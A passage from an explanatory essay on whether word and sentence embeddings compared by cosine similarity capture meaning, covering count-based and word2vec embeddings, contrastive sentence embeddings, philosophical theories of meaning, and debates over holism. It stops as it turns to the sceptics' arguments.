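# Whether word and sentence embeddings compared by cosine similarity capture meaning

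## How embeddings are made, how cosine similarity compares them, and what "meaning" could mean

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a word in a particular context, or a whole sentence. Programs compare two embeddings with a single number, most often their cosine similarity, which is high when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. Search engines use it to find documents that suit a query without sharing its words, and researchers use it to check whether two texts mean the same thing. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also start by replacing each word or word fragment of their input with an embedding. *Distributional Semantics* (Boleda, 2026) describes the approach as one of the foundations of modern deep learning for language.

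People disagree about how embeddings relate to meaning. Some hold that an embedding represents what a word means. Others think it only records which words appear near each other, and many practitioners treat cosine similarity as a useful but sometimes misleading measure. They disagree partly because engineers build embeddings in several ways and cosine similarity behaves differently from one to the next, and partly because "meaning" can refer to several things.

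### Counting neighbours

The simplest embedding is a row of counts. A program goes through a large body of text, stops at every occurrence of a word such as "strawberry", and notes the words within, say, four places on either side. Every word in the vocabulary has its own column, so the row for "strawberry" runs to tens of thousands of numbers, most of them zero. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, print a corner of such a table, counted from Wikipedia:

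| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Nobody told the program that cherries and strawberries are fruit. Their rows look alike because both words keep turning up near "pie" and "sugar".

The idea behind the counting comes from the linguistics of the 1950s. Zellig Harris, an American structural linguist, wrote in 1954 that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", where a word's distribution is the set of contexts in which it occurs. In Britain, J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that you shall know a word "by the company it keeps". These ideas led to the distributional hypothesis, which Lenci (2018), in *Distributional Models of Word Meaning*, states as the claim that words with similar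 contexts have similar meanings. Boleda reverses the direction, saying that similar meanings produce similar distributions and that the method involves inferring the cause from the effect. This inference can fail, since two words may share contexts for some other reason. The weak form of the hypothesis is only that meaning and distribution are correlated, while the strong form is that contexts shape or constitute meaning.

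Someone has to choose how wide a stretch of text counts as "company". Lenci notes that no theory fixes this width, and the choice affects the result. Jurafsky and Martin report an experiment in which a window of two words on each side made the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, the names of other fictional schools. With a window of five, the nearest neighbours included Dumbledore and Malfoy, who are characters at Hogwarts.

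Raw counts also give too much weight to common words, which turn up near everything. The usual remedy is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if each fell at random:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all counted pairs that consist of word w with neighbour c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares of each alone. Jurafsky and Martin treat the table above as the whole corpus, with 11,716 pairs. "Information" and "data" make up 3,982 of them, a share of 0.340. The share expected by chance is 0.658 × 0.484 = 0.318, so the PMI is only 0.09. "Cherry" and "pie" occur together only 442 times, but that is about 21 times as often as chance, so their PMI is 4.38. Most people set negative values to zero (positive PMI, or PPMI), because few corpora are large enough to measure them reliably. For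 example, showing that two one-in-a-million words occur together less often than chance would require measuring a rate below one in a trillion.

### Cosine similarity

To compare two rows, multiply them column by column and add up the products. The sum is their dot product, written u · v, and it is large when both rows have large numbers in the same places. It also grows with the sheer size of the numbers, so frequent words would seem similar to everything. The cosine removes that effect by dividing by the length of each row, where the length |u| is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

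cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are drawn as arrows from the same origin. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Rows of counts contain no negative numbers, so the cosine between two of them ranges from 0 to 1.

Lenci plots four words in three dimensions: dog (3, 0, 4), cat (4, 0, 3), car (0, 3, 2) and van (0, 2, 3). The dot product of dog and cat is 3×4 + 0×0 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Dog and car have a dot product of 8, and car has length √13, or about 3.61, so their cosine is 8/18.03, or about 0.44. The cosine of car and van is 12/13, or about 0.92. The two animals and the two vehicles therefore each have a higher cosine than dog and car, as one would hope.

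Dog and van, however, score 12/18.03, or about 0.67, well above dog and car. The higher score comes from the third column, where dog has a 4, van a 3 and car only a 2, and not from anything about dogs or vans. Someone who saw only the two scores could easily come up with a wrong explanation, such as that dogs travel in vans.

The score also depends on how the builder weighted the counts. On the raw Wikipedia counts above, "digital" and "information" have a cosine of 0.996. After PPMI weighting of the same five columns, it drops to about 0.08, while "cherry" and "strawberry" stay near 0.96. The drop is an artefact of the tiny table. "Digital" and "information" supply 95 per cent of its pairs, so almost nothing can occur with them much more often than chance. In a larger example of Lenci's, with nine context words and PPMI weights, the highest cosines between different words are 0.17 for "dog"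 and "lion" and 0.16 for "bike" and "car". A cosine of 0.16 may therefore be among the highest in one model but typical of unrelated words in another.

Intuitions about distance formed in three dimensions are a poor guide to hundreds. In *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, Karlgren and Kanerva (2021) warn mainly about angles. Two random vectors in 1,000 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, and their cosine typically differs from zero by about 0.03. If the embeddings spread evenly through the space, an angle of 70 degrees, or a cosine of 0.34, is therefore rare and worth attention. Two words that are both close to a third need not be close to each other. "Glass" may be near both "gin" and "silicate", though those two are unrelated. The formula also returns an exact decimal for any pair, including "dodecahedron" and "chilly", for which Karlgren and Kanerva think the right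 response would be no answer.

### Learning embeddings by prediction

Rows of counts are long and mostly zeros. In 2013 a group at Google released word2vec, a program that learns short, dense embeddings, typically a few hundred numbers each, by predicting which words appear near each other. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced negative sampling, the training method used in word2vec's best-known form.

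Every word starts with two lists of random numbers, one for its appearances as the target word (w) and one for its appearances as somebody else's neighbour (c). Take the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", an example from Jurafsky and Martin. The pair "apricot" and "jam" is real. The program makes some false pairs by joining "apricot" to words drawn at random, such as "aardvark". For each pair it computes the dot product w · c and converts it into a probability that the pair is real, using the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Then it shifts the numbers slightly, to raise the probability for "jam" and lower it for "aardvark". With k false pairs for every real one, training pushes up the quantity

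log σ(w · c) + k × (average of log σ(−w · n) over random words n)

Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 false pairs per true pair useful for small corpora and 2 to 5 enough for large ones. After training on perhaps billions of words, the engineer discards the guessing task and keeps the list of numbers learned for each target word as that word's embedding. These embeddings are static, meaning that a word has the same embedding in every sentence.

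This looks like a different business from counting. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that it is closely related. Consider a single pair of words, and write #(w, c) for the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) for the counts of each word, and |D| for the number of pairs in the whole corpus. During training the program meets the pair as a real one #(w, c) times. It meets the same pair as a false one about k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| times, because chance throws the two words together at that rate. The best possible guess is the real share of all these meetings. For σ to give that share, the dot product must equal the logarithm of real meetings divided by false ones:

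w · c = log [ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

A program that plays the guessing game perfectly therefore reproduces the table of PMI values, with every value lowered by the same constant. Using natural logarithms, "cherry" and "pie", at 21 times chance and with k = 5, would have a dot product of about 1.4. Factorisation means writing a large table as the product of two smaller ones, which here are the target lists and the neighbour lists. It is implicit in this case because the program never writes down the large table.

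The result has two limits that matter for the cosine. First, the formula applies to the dot product of a target list with a neighbour list, whereas users compare two target lists. Second, the formula does not determine the cosine between words that are only partly alike, because different lists can yield the same dot products, which is called rescaling freedom. If two words had exactly the same PMI with every neighbour, their target lists would be identical, barring odd cases, and their cosine would be 1. Levy and Goldberg wrote that they knew of no formal proof that the method gives similar words a high dot product.

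The proof also assumes lists long enough to reproduce every cell of the table. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, point out that this never holds in practice, so that what matters is which compressed version of the table the program learns. They solved the problem for a simplified word2vec that behaves much like the original. Its target is the relative departure from chance,

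[P(w, c) − P(w)P(c)] / ½[P(w, c) + P(w)P(c)]

which stays between −2 and 2 where PMI would plunge to minus infinity for words that never meet. Training picks up the strongest patterns in this table one at a time, until it has used up the available dimensions. On Wikipedia each of the leading patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic. A short embedding is thus a summary of a word's company, and the fainter regularities drop out of it.

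### Words in context and whole sentences

A static embedding gives "mouse" the same numbers in "a mouse ran" and "a mouse broke", though the first is an animal and the second very likely a device. Contextual embeddings change with the surrounding words. A transformer, the type of network inside today's language models, starts from a table with one embedding for each word or fragment. Boleda likens these to static embeddings. Each layer of the network then updates every word's embedding by mixing in numbers from the other words, using weights it computes from the embeddings themselves. Engineers train the whole network to predict either words hidden within a text, as in Google's BERT, or the next word, as in chatbots.

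In BERT, "mouse" has different embeddings in the two sentences because information flows in both directions. A standard next-word model passes information only from left to right, so its embedding for "mouse" would be the same in both, and the difference would first appear at "ran" or "broke". Each layer also produces its own embeddings. A cosine between two words in such a model therefore depends on which texts, positions and layer the embeddings come from, and all three have to be specified.

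For a whole sentence, the crudest embedding is the average of the embeddings of its words. With static embeddings an average ignores order entirely: "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" receive the same numbers and a cosine of exactly 1. Averaging contextual embeddings avoids that exact collision, but predicting words gives a network no particular reason to put paraphrases close together. Modern sentence embeddings therefore come from a further round of training, called contrastive. The engineer collects pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer. The network embeds a text a, its partner p and a batch of unrelated texts, and training reduces the quantity

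−log [ exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(a, b)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the partner and all the unrelated texts b. The quantity is small when a is much closer to its partner than to anything else in the batch. The constant τ, the temperature, sets how much a small lead counts. At τ = 0.05, a lead of 0.1 in cosine makes the partner about seven times as heavy in the sum as its rival.

This form of contrastive training adjusts the cosine itself, whereas word2vec learns through plain dot products and users apply the cosine afterwards. There is therefore better reason to expect the cosine to carry information here, but which information depends on the training pairs. A network trained on questions and answers will give "How tall is Everest?" and "8,849 metres" a high cosine similarity, even though the two texts are not synonymous.

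### What "meaning" could mean

One view is that meaning is reference, the relation between an expression and the things it is about. For example, a natural way to explain what "red" means is to point at something red. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, uses the question of what "red" means to stump students, who know what red is but cannot define it. Reference can depend on the occasion. When Boleda says "the cat is sleeping" at home one afternoon, "the cat" refers to a particular cat, Lola. The corresponding notion for a whole sentence is its truth conditions, the situations in which it would be true. Two words are then synonyms if swapping one for the other never changes a sentence's truth conditions.

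Words with the same meaning in this sense can appear in different contexts. "Water" and "H₂O" refer to the same substance, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that "H₂O" would be out of place in a hiking guide. Embeddings built from neighbouring words will reflect this difference. Whether that is an error depends on whether tone and genre are part of meaning, and Jurafsky and Martin think they are.

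Another tradition in philosophy holds that a sentence's meaning lies in its inferential role, which is what follows from it and what it follows from. Anyone who understands "Sam bought the book from Ling" can conclude that Ling sold the book to Sam. Inference often runs only one way. For example, if something is a dog, it is an animal, but not the reverse. The cosine of "dog" and "animal" is the same in either order, so a single score cannot show which one implies the other, even if the embeddings themselves contain that information.

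Linguists also describe meaning through relations between words. "Couch" and "sofa" are synonyms, "hot" and "cold" are opposites, a dog is a kind of animal, and a wheel is part of a car. They separately distinguish relatedness from similarity. Coffee and a cup are related because people drink coffee from cups, but they share almost no features, whereas a cup and a mug are similar because they are the same kind of thing. All these relations can make words appear in similar contexts, and cosine similarity places them all on one scale.

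Finally, "meaning" could mean similarity as people judge it. Psychologists and linguists ask volunteers to rate how similar pairs of words are, then average the answers. In SimLex-999, a collection of such ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, "vanish" and "disappear" score 9.8, "muscle" and "bone" 3.65, and "hole" and "agreement" 0.3. Like cosine similarity, these ratings give one graded number for each pair, so they are the easiest kind of meaning to test it against. They differ from the other kinds of meaning because a score of 3.65 for "muscle" and "bone" doesn't show what either word refers to or what can be inferred from it.

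### Three claims that the dispute runs together

"Embeddings capture meaning" can mean at least three things. The most modest claim is that embeddings contain information about meaning that some procedure could extract. Researchers test this by fitting a probe, a simple classifier or formula, to predict some property from the embeddings. The evidence for this claim is strong. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trained word embeddings on Wikipedia using only which words occur together. The embeddings of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, and a linear probe could recover the date from the embedding of a year.

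Karkada and colleagues also showed why the months form a circle. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they fall in the year, and they proved that this pattern makes the embeddings vary over the calendar as sine waves, the slowest of which traces the circle. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because the time of year also affects which words many other words appear with.

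A stronger claim is that the cosine recovers this information. The months show how this claim can fail while the modest one holds. In the idealised version of the theory, the cosine of two months depends only on the gap between them. March and May are then equally close to April, and neither score can be used to work out which month comes first. A probe can still find the order in the arrangement of all twelve embeddings.

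The strongest claim is that an embedding is a meaning, or represents one. This takes more than containing information. Tree rings contain information about past rainfall that a botanist can read, but few people would call a ring a statement about rain. What else it takes depends on one's view of meaning. A good embedding may already qualify if a word's meaning is its place among other words. But if meaning is reference, we also need to know what connects the embedding of "Lola" to the individual with that name.

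A person may accept the first claim and reject the other two. One can also consistently trust the cosine as a measure while taking no view on representation, or hold that embeddings represent meanings but the cosine compares them poorly. The three claims therefore need different evidence. A successful probe supports the first claim but does not test the cosine. Agreement between cosines and human ratings supports the cosine as a measure of the kind of similarity the raters had in mind. Neither result settles whether an embedding represents a meaning, because that depends partly on what representing requires, which no score measures.

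## The view that an embedding represents a word's meaning

People who think an embedding represents meaning usually start from the idea that a word's meaning lies in how it is used. Wittgenstein wrote in 1953 that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". On this view, knowing the word "oculist" means knowing when to say it and how to understand it when others do, and doesn't require being able to define it. In 1991 the psychologists George Miller and Walter Charles turned this idea into a hypothesis about learning. They proposed that people meet a word many times, and that from these encounters their minds form an abstract summary of the contexts in which it belongs. Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, places this hypothesis at the centre of the modern debate. An embedding is also a summary of contexts, so if Miller and Charles are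 right, it is the same kind of thing as a speaker's knowledge of a word, though a program makes it by cruder means.

Wittgenstein may not offer this view much support. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that some scholars read him as rejecting every theory of meaning, and that his notion of use included what people do as well as what they say. In one of Wittgenstein's first examples, a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings one. A transcript would include the word but leave out the assistant's action. Miller and Charles also counted the situation, as well as the surrounding words, as context. According to Lenci, researchers work mainly from text because computers handle it much better than images or video, so a text embedding approximates use in the full sense.

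Lenci illustrates the weak version of the distributional hypothesis with Beth Levin's 1993 work on English verbs. She grouped verbs that allow the same sentence patterns, then looked for what the members of each group had in common. The patterns were her evidence about meaning and did not have to be part of it. In the strong version, encounters with a word in context help form the speaker's representation of it. For example, English speakers mostly use "cause" for bad events, and Onnis and colleagues argued that these contexts give the verb a negative connotation, which affects how people process sentences containing it.

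Even this strong version is a claim about how meanings form, and one could accept it without thinking that a summary of a word's contexts is its meaning. Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, go further and identify a word's meaning with an abstraction over its uses. The best-known early evidence bears more directly on the claim about learning.

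### A vocabulary test

*A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) tries to explain how children learn words so quickly. An American seventh grader, aged about twelve, learns 10 to 15 new words a day, mostly by reading. But studies of children's reading suggest a gain of about one word per 20 paragraphs, and a typical seventh grader reads fewer than 50 paragraphs a day, which would account for fewer than three new words. Landauer and Dumais proposed that each paragraph also teaches children something about words that do not appear in it. For example, a reader who meets "gears" near "cars" in one place and "brakes" near "cars" in another has learned something about how gears relate to brakes.

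They tested the idea with latent semantic analysis, a method that builds embeddings by compressing a table of word counts. Their text was 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students. The table had a row for each of 60,768 words and a column for each of 30,473 articles, with longer articles cut to their first 2,000 characters. They took logarithms of the counts and gave less weight to words spread evenly across articles. They then used singular value decomposition to replace the 30,473 numbers in each row with about 300, chosen to preserve as much of the table's pattern as possible.

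Landauer and Dumais used a story about three houses to explain why compression might help. Jack, looking down from a hill, estimates that house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. He tells Jill these distances by telephone and adds that all three houses stand on one straight road. The longest distance must then equal the sum of the other two, so Jill corrects the figures to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Knowing the right number of dimensions lets her use each estimate to improve the others. Fitting tens of thousands of words into 300 dimensions can likewise improve the estimated similarity of two words that never occur together.

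The test was 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Each question gave a word and four alternatives, and the program chose the alternative whose embedding had the highest cosine with that of the question word. It scored 51.5 out of 80, or 64.4 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 64.5 per cent on the same questions. The program's score included a quarter of a point for each of six questions with words missing from the encyclopedia; it answered 50 of the other 74 correctly. Among the wrong answers, students tended to choose those with higher cosines more often, with a correlation of 0.44.

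Landauer and Dumais offered a conservative and a radical reading of their results. The conservative reading is that text alone contains much of the information needed to answer common vocabulary questions. The score supports this well, especially since the program ignored word order. The radical reading is that people learn in a similar way. For this, they relied on a further result, that the program gained close to as much per paragraph as a schoolchild, mostly through indirect inference. That makes the mechanism a candidate explanation of how children learn, but a different mechanism could produce the same rate.

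The match with the applicants is also less impressive than it looks. They were mostly still learning English, and an equal score on one kind of question does not imply equal knowledge of the words. Landauer and Dumais said they were measuring only the relative similarity of words, not grammar or knowledge of what the words refer to. They also tried many numbers of dimensions and reported the most successful. Corrected for guessing, the score was about 53 per cent with 300 dimensions, 13 per cent with two or three, and 16 per cent with no compression. Scores stayed above 45 per cent over a fairly broad range around 300, so the number of dimensions only had to be roughly right.

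Landauer and Dumais said their method expressed a belief that whatever captures much of how people use words captures much of what we mean by meaning. The TOEFL score cannot establish that belief, because someone who accepts only the weak hypothesis, and thinks that meaning causes use, would expect the same score.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Conceptual role theory, a theory in the philosophy of mind, provides a reason to think that meaning consists in relations. According to this theory, a concept's identity is determined wholly or mostly by its connections to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) used the theory in *Meaning without reference in large language models* to answer critics who say that a system trained only on text has no access to meaning because it has no access to the things words refer to.

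Piantadosi and Hill's main example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or intelligent ants that use pheromones as stamps. Nobody learned the word by surveying these possibilities, but we recognise them all as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. They conclude that the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mainly in its ties to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with one. Similarly, F = ma does not quite define force, mass or acceleration, but it relates the three, and people can think with it while having little idea what forces ultimately are. Some phrases, such as "perpetual motion machine", have meaning even though they could not refer to anything.

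Piantadosi and Hill argue that a program could pick up such roles from text because text contains clues to the people's concepts that produced it, much as the moon's movements contain clues to the gravity that produced them. Researchers can then test whether a particular model has recovered the roles by examining how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some words and absent for others.

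*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this argument among the main replies to sceptics. It also cites a 2022 poll in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

It may still seem odd that a list of numbers could mean anything. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, use fractions to explain how it might. A computer with no built-in fractions can store 1/2 as the pair (1, 2) and 1/3 as the pair (1, 3), and add them with this rule:

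(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

The rule gives (5, 6), which matches the correct sum, 5/6. The 1 in the pair (1, 2) is a numerator only because of how the rules for adding and multiplying use it. Under other rules, the same pair could be a position on a chessboard. Logicians call this technique, in which one system's operations reproduce the behaviour of another, Church encoding. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, similarly calls a single embedding "just a bunch of numbers" that becomes meaningful only in relation to the others.

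This argument gives only limited support to the view that an embedding represents a word's meaning. In the fractions example, the meaning comes from the operations. Piantadosi and colleagues likewise include in a vector's role everything the system computes with it, and distances and angles are only the most basic part. A table of word2vec embeddings, separated from any network that uses them, has little beyond those distances and angles. Piantadosi and colleagues also propose that the mind transforms a stored concept vector in different ways for different tasks, such as judging similarity. If so, human concepts could all be vectors even if the cosine between two stored vectors were a poor guide to how similar people find the concepts.

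Inference is a further problem for this view, because much of a concept's role lies in the inferences it supports. Driving a car implies driving a vehicle but not driving a van, yet "car", "vehicle" and "van" are all close together in an embedding space. Lenci concluded in 2008 that distance could be at most a proxy for a general, unspecified similarity. He also agreed with the critics about reference, since someone could read many pages about aardvarks and still fail to recognise one at the zoo.

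Lenci nevertheless thought that distributional semantics deserved its name. People probably learn words such as "society" and "idea" mainly from language, but would struggle to learn "dog" or "walk" without some experience of dogs and walking. He therefore suggested a division of labour between knowledge from text and knowledge from the senses. On this view, an embedding represents part of a word's meaning, and a larger part for words like "society" than for words like "dog".

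### Words and speakers

Westera and Boleda agree that embeddings alone do not account for truth, entailment or reference, but they argue, more boldly, that a theory of word meaning does not need to. They distinguish expression meaning, which a phrase has apart from any particular use, from speaker meaning, which is what somebody means by the phrase on a particular occasion. A person who says "The red cat is chasing a mouse" may mean a ginger cat, a cat painted red or, in the right setting, even a red car driving behind a motorbike.

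Expression meaning has to be the common starting point for all these uses. They argue that a definition cannot be that starting point because the uses of most words, such as Wittgenstein's example "game", overlap without sharing a definable core. But the uses all belong to the same word, so the natural candidate for its meaning is an abstraction over all of them, which is what distributional methods produce.

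Westera and Boleda follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson in holding that "words do not refer, speakers do". They argue that a speaker can use "cat" to talk about cats because the community often uses it that way, so there is no need to add that the word itself refers to cats. They treat entailment the same way. A program computes the embedding of "cat" from occurrences of the word, not from cats, so the embedding models knowledge about the word. Being a cat entails being an animal, but being the word "cat" rules out being the word "animal". They therefore think it is a mistake to expect the embedding to capture the entailment from being a cat to being an animal.

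This is a good answer to anyone who assumes without argument that meaning must include truth conditions. Most people would say that "Jack and Jill got married" means that they married each other. But a speaker can add "to their respective childhood friends" without contradiction, so the intuition is about what a typical speaker would mean, not what the words mean on every occasion. Other intuitions may not be like this. The earlier inference from Sam's buying the book to Ling's selling it holds on practically any occasion, and a critic could reasonably say that this is because of what "buy" and "sell" mean.

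The answer also concedes that the embedding of "cat" is at best a stand-in for information about cats, which is what people looking for meaning in it usually hope to find. Expression meaning still has to help a hearer get from "cat" to cats and not to dogs. Westera and Boleda say that an embedding can do this because past uses of the word included referring to cats. But a text corpus usually preserves only the words of those uses, not what they referred to. Westera and Boleda accept that a text-only model has to infer the missing information from patterns in the text, and they count images and sounds as legitimate contexts. They expect embeddings to model expression meaning better the more closely the data resemble a learner's experience, so a text-only embedding is a limited model of it.

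Their argument also mostly concerns single words. They concede that distributional methods on their own do poorly on longer expressions, and they leave open how far the meanings of expressions combine before a speaker's intentions play a role. The argument therefore gives little reason to regard a sentence embedding as the meaning of a sentence. It also does not show that cosine similarity measures similarity of meaning, since they note that technical measures of similarity need not match similarity of meaning in the ordinary sense.

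Westera and Boleda answer the objection by narrowing the claim. The narrower claim is that a word's embedding summarises how people use the word, and that a hearer could start from this summary to work out what a speaker means. That is plausible, but it leaves truth and reference to the speaker. A critic can accept it and still object that most people wanted a theory of meaning to explain truth and reference.

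Contextual embeddings fit this picture fairly well, since adjusting a word's embedding to the surrounding text looks like a move from expression meaning towards speaker meaning. Grindrod (2026) builds a theory of context on this process in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*. He assumes that a language model interprets a sentence by assigning contextual embeddings to its words, an assumption he calls controversial. In its favour, he notes that embeddings are useful for many language tasks besides the one they are trained on. He thinks this partly vindicates the distributional approach, although the weak hypothesis would also predict it, as it would the TOEFL score.

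### If every position depends on every other

A theory is holistic if it makes a word's meaning depend on its relations to other words. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure compared French "mouton" with English "sheep". "Mouton" covers both the animal and its meat, but English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. "Sheep" and "mouton" therefore contrast with different words and differ in what Saussure called value. Embeddings are literally holistic. In latent semantic analysis, changing a single count usually changes every number in every word's compressed embedding.

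The main philosophical objection is that if a word's meaning were its exact position among all the others, two speakers would never mean the same thing by any word, because no two people have heard and read the same things. Learning one new word would also change the meanings of all the old ones. It would then be hard to explain how anyone communicates. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) apply this objection to embeddings in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*. They draw on an older dispute in which the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued against Paul Churchland, who had proposed treating patterns of activity in groups of neurons as points in a space, with nearby points similar in meaning.

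Fodor and Lepore objected to the reply that communication requires only similar meanings, not identical ones. They argued that any two things are similar in some respect, so the respect has to be specified. A vector theorist can define similarity as closeness in the space, but closeness depends on the dimensions. Fodor and Lepore imagined dimensions that themselves had meanings, such as blueness or height. The theorist would then need a principled way to decide which properties serve as dimensions and which are built out of them, and they thought no one had found one. They added that the theory offered no way to measure similarity between spaces with different dimensions, and two people might well have such spaces.

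Churchland replied in 1998 with a mathematical measure of similarity between spaces that have different numbers of dimensions. One way to compare such spaces is to ignore the coordinates and use the distances between words within each space. Suppose that in one person's space the cosines are 0.8 for dog and cat, 0.2 for dog and car, and 0.1 for cat and car, and that in another person's they are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The coordinates may have nothing in common, but both spaces rank the three pairs in the same order.

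Grindrod and colleagues adopt a view of this kind, which they call differential. They hold that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and they use its nearest neighbours as a practical test. Rotating the whole space changes the coordinates but leaves every cosine the same, so on this view it changes no meanings. They also point out that an embedding's dimensions do not stand for properties such as blueness, so no one has to decide which properties deserve a dimension.

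The number of dimensions in the space also has to be chosen, and two words might be close together with one number and far apart with another. Grindrod and colleagues treat this as a setting to adjust by experiment, saying that too few dimensions lose information and too many are merely redundant. The results of Landauer and Dumais suggest that the choice matters more than this. Their uncompressed table had far more dimensions than the compressed one but scored 16 per cent, against 53 for the compressed table. They settled on about 300 dimensions because that number worked best on a test that people had written. If human judgements of similarity are needed to choose the space, the space cannot by itself explain what similarity of meaning is, and to that extent Fodor and Lepore's complaint still holds.

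Grindrod and colleagues also measured how much embeddings change when the corpus grows. They built a simple table of counts from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, and then added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words, set in a café. The nearest neighbours of "glass", which Stein uses twice and Hemingway five times, changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table". "Know", which Stein uses 1,405 times and Hemingway three times, kept the same nine nearest neighbours in the same order. Its cosines changed only slightly, with the one for its closest neighbour, "understand", going from 0.95231 to 0.95284.

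Grindrod and colleagues repeated the exercise with word2vec, training it first on 143 million words of Wikipedia and then on the same text plus the 21 million words of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. "Atomism" occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia. Adding the encyclopedia changed three of its ten nearest neighbours, and the new ones included "stoics" and "metaphysics". "Can" kept the same ten neighbours, and only the last two swapped places. They conclude that instability mostly affects rare words and words that people have begun to use differently, where a theory of meaning ought to reflect a change.

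These results show that the most extreme form of the objection, that any change alters everything to a damaging degree, does not hold for neighbour lists. They are weaker evidence that two speakers share meanings, because in each experiment the larger corpus contained all of the smaller one, whereas two people's experience of language overlaps only in part. "Know" may also have been stable partly because raw counts make common words look alike. Its second-nearest neighbour in Stein is "it", ahead of "see" and "think". Word2vec starts from random numbers, so training it twice on the same text gives somewhat different embeddings. With only one model for each corpus, there is no way to separate the effect of the added text from this random variation.

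Grindrod and colleagues suggest two possible answers to the question of how similar two meanings must be for communication to succeed. The first is that success may come in degrees. Suppose a guest says that he likes peas, and his host serves marrowfat peas, which the guest dislikes. They had slightly different things in mind from the start, but the difference didn't matter until the meal. The second is that researchers could find the threshold by observing when people complain of being misunderstood. Both answers are reasonable, but the second again relies on people's reactions rather than on the geometry.

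### Matching one space to another

Comparing neighbour lists requires knowing which word in one space corresponds to which word in the other. Within a single language, one can usually match words by spelling. For example, in 2016 Hamilton and colleagues built embeddings from texts of different periods and rotated the resulting spaces to align them. As Grindrod and colleagues recount, Hamilton's group checked the result against known changes in meaning, such as the shift of "awful" from "awe-inspiring" to "very bad". But matching words by spelling assumes part of the answer if the question is whether two people mean the same thing by a word.

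Piantadosi and Hill cite 2017 work by Lample and colleagues, who aligned word embeddings from different languages and translated between them without being told which words or phrases corresponded. This is a stronger reply to Fodor and Lepore than a comparison of neighbour lists, because it shows that two separately built spaces can sometimes share enough structure for a program to find the correspondence from that structure alone.

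The circle of months described earlier helps show why this requires a large vocabulary. If the twelve months were evenly spaced, turning the circle by a month or flipping it over would leave every cosine between them unchanged, so one could not tell from the relations among the months alone which one was April. Their relations to other words, such as "snow" and "harvest", can identify it. The dependence of each word on all the others, which seemed to threaten shared meaning, therefore also makes it possible to match words across spaces.

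Still, a successful match does not show that meaning consists in these relations. Speakers of different languages live in much the same world and talk about many of the same things, so the weak hypothesis also predicts that their words will form similar patterns. Someone who knew neither Spanish nor English could use such an alignment to pair "perro" with "dog" without knowing what either word refers to.

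## The view that embeddings and their cosines carry no meaning

Sceptics think that any embedding made from text is in much the same position as a person who pairs "perro" with "dog" without knowing either language. That person has learned how two sets of words line up, but nothing about dogs. Sceptics give four arguments for this view, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

### Learning from form alone

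In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up a word leads only to more Chinese words. The philosopher John Searle had made a related point in 1980 by imagining a person in a room who answers Chinese questions by following rules for matching characters. People outside might think the person speaks Chinese, though the person understands none of the answers. Kennington applies Harnad's problem to text, which he considers as ungrounded as any other string of symbols.

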